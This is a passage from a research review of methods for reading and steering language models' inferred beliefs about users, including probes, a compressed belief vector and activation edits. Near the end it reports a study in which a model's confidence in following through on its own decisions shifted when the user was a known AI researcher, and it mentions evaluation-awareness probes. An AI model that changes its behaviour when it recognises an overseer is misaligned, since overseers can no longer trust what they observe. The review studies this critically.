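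But a near-perfect AUROC does not mean that a neuron represents gender. The list for non-binary users includes seven neurons that the same study excludes from its other circuits because they are active on every task. Six of them have AUROCs below 0.05, which separate the groups as well as scores above 0.95 but in the opposite direction. These neurons' share of the output apparently falls when the share from more specialised neurons rises. The search also covers so many neurons that some will separate a set of examples by chance. The study did not steer the gender neurons, and it notes that the model's inferences are "not stored in a fixed token position".

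### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues look for one small set of numbers that both reveals the model's beliefs and can change them. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two frozen copies of the same model. The teacher reads the conversation, and the student sees only a multiple-choice question about the user. The researchers take the teacher's activation h(c) at the last token of the conversation c, and a matrix A compresses it:

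v = A h(c)

In these models the activation has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. A second matrix B writes v into the student's activation at the same layer:

h′ = h(question) + Bv

The columns of B are perpendicular and have length 1, so B doesn't stretch or shrink v. Let b(c) be the model's answer distribution when it sees both the conversation and the question, and b̂(c) the student's. Training changes only A and B, to minimise

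average of KL(b(c) ‖ b̂(c))

over conversations and attributes. The student never sees the conversation, so everything it learns about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

They trained on about 50,000 conversations and adversarial prompts. The compression lost little information about the model's beliefs. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes predicting the model's most likely answer had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.67 on the compressed vector v and 0.70 on the full activation, compared with 0.32 on random vectors.

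To change a belief, for example from male to female, the researchers added the difference between the two groups' average v to the activation through B. They compared this with the same procedure on the full activation and with adding random directions of equal size. The flip rate is the share of the model's answers that changed.

| Model | Through v | Full activation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
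| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Part of this advantage comes from training, which optimised B to change the answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, the same kind of answer that the flip rate measures. The differences in the full activation come from the same conversations but were not optimised to affect anything. Evidence from other behaviour would be more convincing. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changes a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. Editing the inferred intent also affects whether the model refuses a request, although the training questions never mention refusal.

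The edits are not very selective either. In Llama, changing one attribute also flipped the answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average. Some of this leakage may be legitimate, since evidence that a user has a low income might also change a good estimate of their education. The 37% figure alone doesn't separate such changes from those caused by imprecise edits.

The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style are almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.91. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the model uses a single direction to classify users. But slightly more than half of the data is adversarial prompts from one collection, and the rest is ordinary chat from another. So the shared direction may partly distinguish the collections, much as some probes for evaluation awareness distinguish benchmarks from chat.

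### Why cue-trained probes fail on natural chats

Holmov and colleagues also tested the common practice, used by Neplenbroek and colleagues, of training probes on conversations in which users state their attributes. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" before everyday tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then tested these probes, and the ones trained on the model's own answers, on both kinds of data. The scores are macro-averaged F1 for Llama, where chance is about 0.34.

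| Probe trained on | Stated attributes | Natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attributes | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Model's answers, full activation | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Model's answers, through v | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The cue-trained probes are nearly perfect on new sentences of the same type but only slightly better than chance on natural conversations. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off between classes, also falls from 1.00 to 0.66, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the whole drop.

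Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated attributes may produce different representations from inferred ones. However, their test changes several things at once, and the comparison doesn't show which matters most. The cue sentences have only four wordings per value and come before one of 100 tasks, while the natural conversations are far more varied. The label also changes, from what the user said to what the model answers when asked. Still, the comparison shows that a score of 0.99 on stated attributes is weak evidence of how well a probe will recover the model's estimates in ordinary use.

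### A belief held before the question, or formed by it

Asking a model about its user could produce an estimate that the model didn't already have, just as asking someone to guess a stranger's age can. A left-to-right model's activations for a conversation don't depend on anything that follows, which rules out part of this problem. In Belief Self-Distillation, A reads the last token before the question, so the question can't have changed what A reads. The same is true of Choi and colleagues' decoder on PRISM. In their two synthetic datasets, though, the decoder reads the user's whole message, including the request that calls for the attribute, so the model may have formed the belief while reading that request.

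Even when the activations come first, the label comes afterwards. The model in the keyboard example that ignores handovers would answer a question about the typist using the log-odds

ln(P(child)/P(parent)) = (playful messages − businesslike messages) × ln 4

Suppose the model's activations contain only the two message counts, and the model calculates the log-odds only when someone asks. A linear probe trained on the model's answers could still predict them perfectly, because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the counts. The probe would then appear to detect a belief that the model hadn't yet formed.

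The bottleneck in Belief Self-Distillation doesn't rule out this possibility. The 13 attributes have 44 values in total, and the probabilities for each attribute add up to 1, so 31 numbers are enough to specify all the answers. Since v has 128 numbers, it could hold a good deal of raw evidence, from which the student could infer the answers when given the question. A tighter bottleneck would be more informative, especially if v also predicted answers about attributes left out of the training.

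A better way to find out whether a belief exists before the question is to avoid asking about the user at all. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as slang or cultural references and one without. Both ended with the same request for five films. They measured the size of the internal difference between the two, at the last token of the request:

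size = ‖activation with cues − activation without cues‖ / ‖activation for the request alone‖

Across five models, this size tended to be larger when the recommendations changed more. For cues associated with Black users, its correlation with the change in the films' plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. The highest correlation for any group was 0.87. Cues associated with white users didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and their correlations were much weaker.

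Yan and colleagues also removed the average difference from the activations while the model wrote its answer, which is close to the experiment that Chen and colleagues' study lacked. This reduced the tailoring in some models and for some attributes. It often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing the effect of one attribute while keeping that of another was less reliable.

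Something in the activations influences the answer even when the model isn't asked about the user, but it is less clear that this is a belief about the user. After a conversation that mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, the model may suggest films about Black culture because the subject has come up, even if it has made no estimate of the user's race. The correlations also come from layers that the researchers selected because changes there affected the output, so some relationship was likely.

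Their results also suggest a problem with using behaviour as a label. When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, the cues' effects on the activations largely added up, but the recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. A list of only five films can't reflect everything that the activations contain. A revealed belief could therefore look weaker in a conversation with several cues, even if the internal estimate were the same.

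Models can also respond to who the user is in ways that no question about the user's attributes would reveal. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names and email addresses of different users. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, the model's confidence that it would follow through on its own decisions fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. Across the main experiments on two Claude models, the visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials, though only summaries of the reasoning were available. The model was told the user's identity and didn't have to infer it, but the example shows that behaviour can depend on the user even when the model neither mentions them nor answers questions about them.

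Blocking attention could test more directly when a belief forms. Researchers could ask the model about the user but prevent the question from attending to any part of the conversation except its last token, at every layer. The model's answers should stay mostly the same if it has already stored its estimate at that token, but get much worse if it normally draws on the earlier conversation when asked. Researchers would have to repeat the test with other tokens, because the circuit study suggests that inferences have no fixed position.

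### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Choi and colleagues accept that their tests don't identify the model's "true" representation of the user, and they doubt that such a thing is always well defined. They argue that a readout is good enough for most purposes if it consistently predicts the model's behaviour, including after a wide range of interventions. Holmov and colleagues take a similar view and cite the philosophical position that a belief is whatever best explains and predicts behaviour.

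This is a reasonable standard for many uses, because a readout that correctly predicts the model's answer is useful regardless of when the model forms its belief about the user. For example, someone who wants a warning that a chatbot is about to treat them as a man doesn't need to know whether it inferred their gender two messages ago or will infer it while answering.

The difference matters more for correcting a mistake. If the model stores its estimate of the user's gender and later answers depend on it, changing the estimate once may be enough. If the model infers the gender again whenever a question requires it, the mistake can recur in the next answer. The failure of one-layer steering may be a sign of this repeated inference, since the original evidence remains in the layers that the edit doesn't reach.

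The standard is also hard to meet, as the female characters in Llama's stories show in Choi and colleagues' own study. A decoder that reports "male" for a user may correctly predict the infobox and the obituary, but it will be wrong about the story. They excluded the story request as biased, which makes sense if the aim is to find a belief that the request obscures. But a readout meant to predict behaviour has to predict the story too, and one that returns a single gender per conversation can't predict all three.
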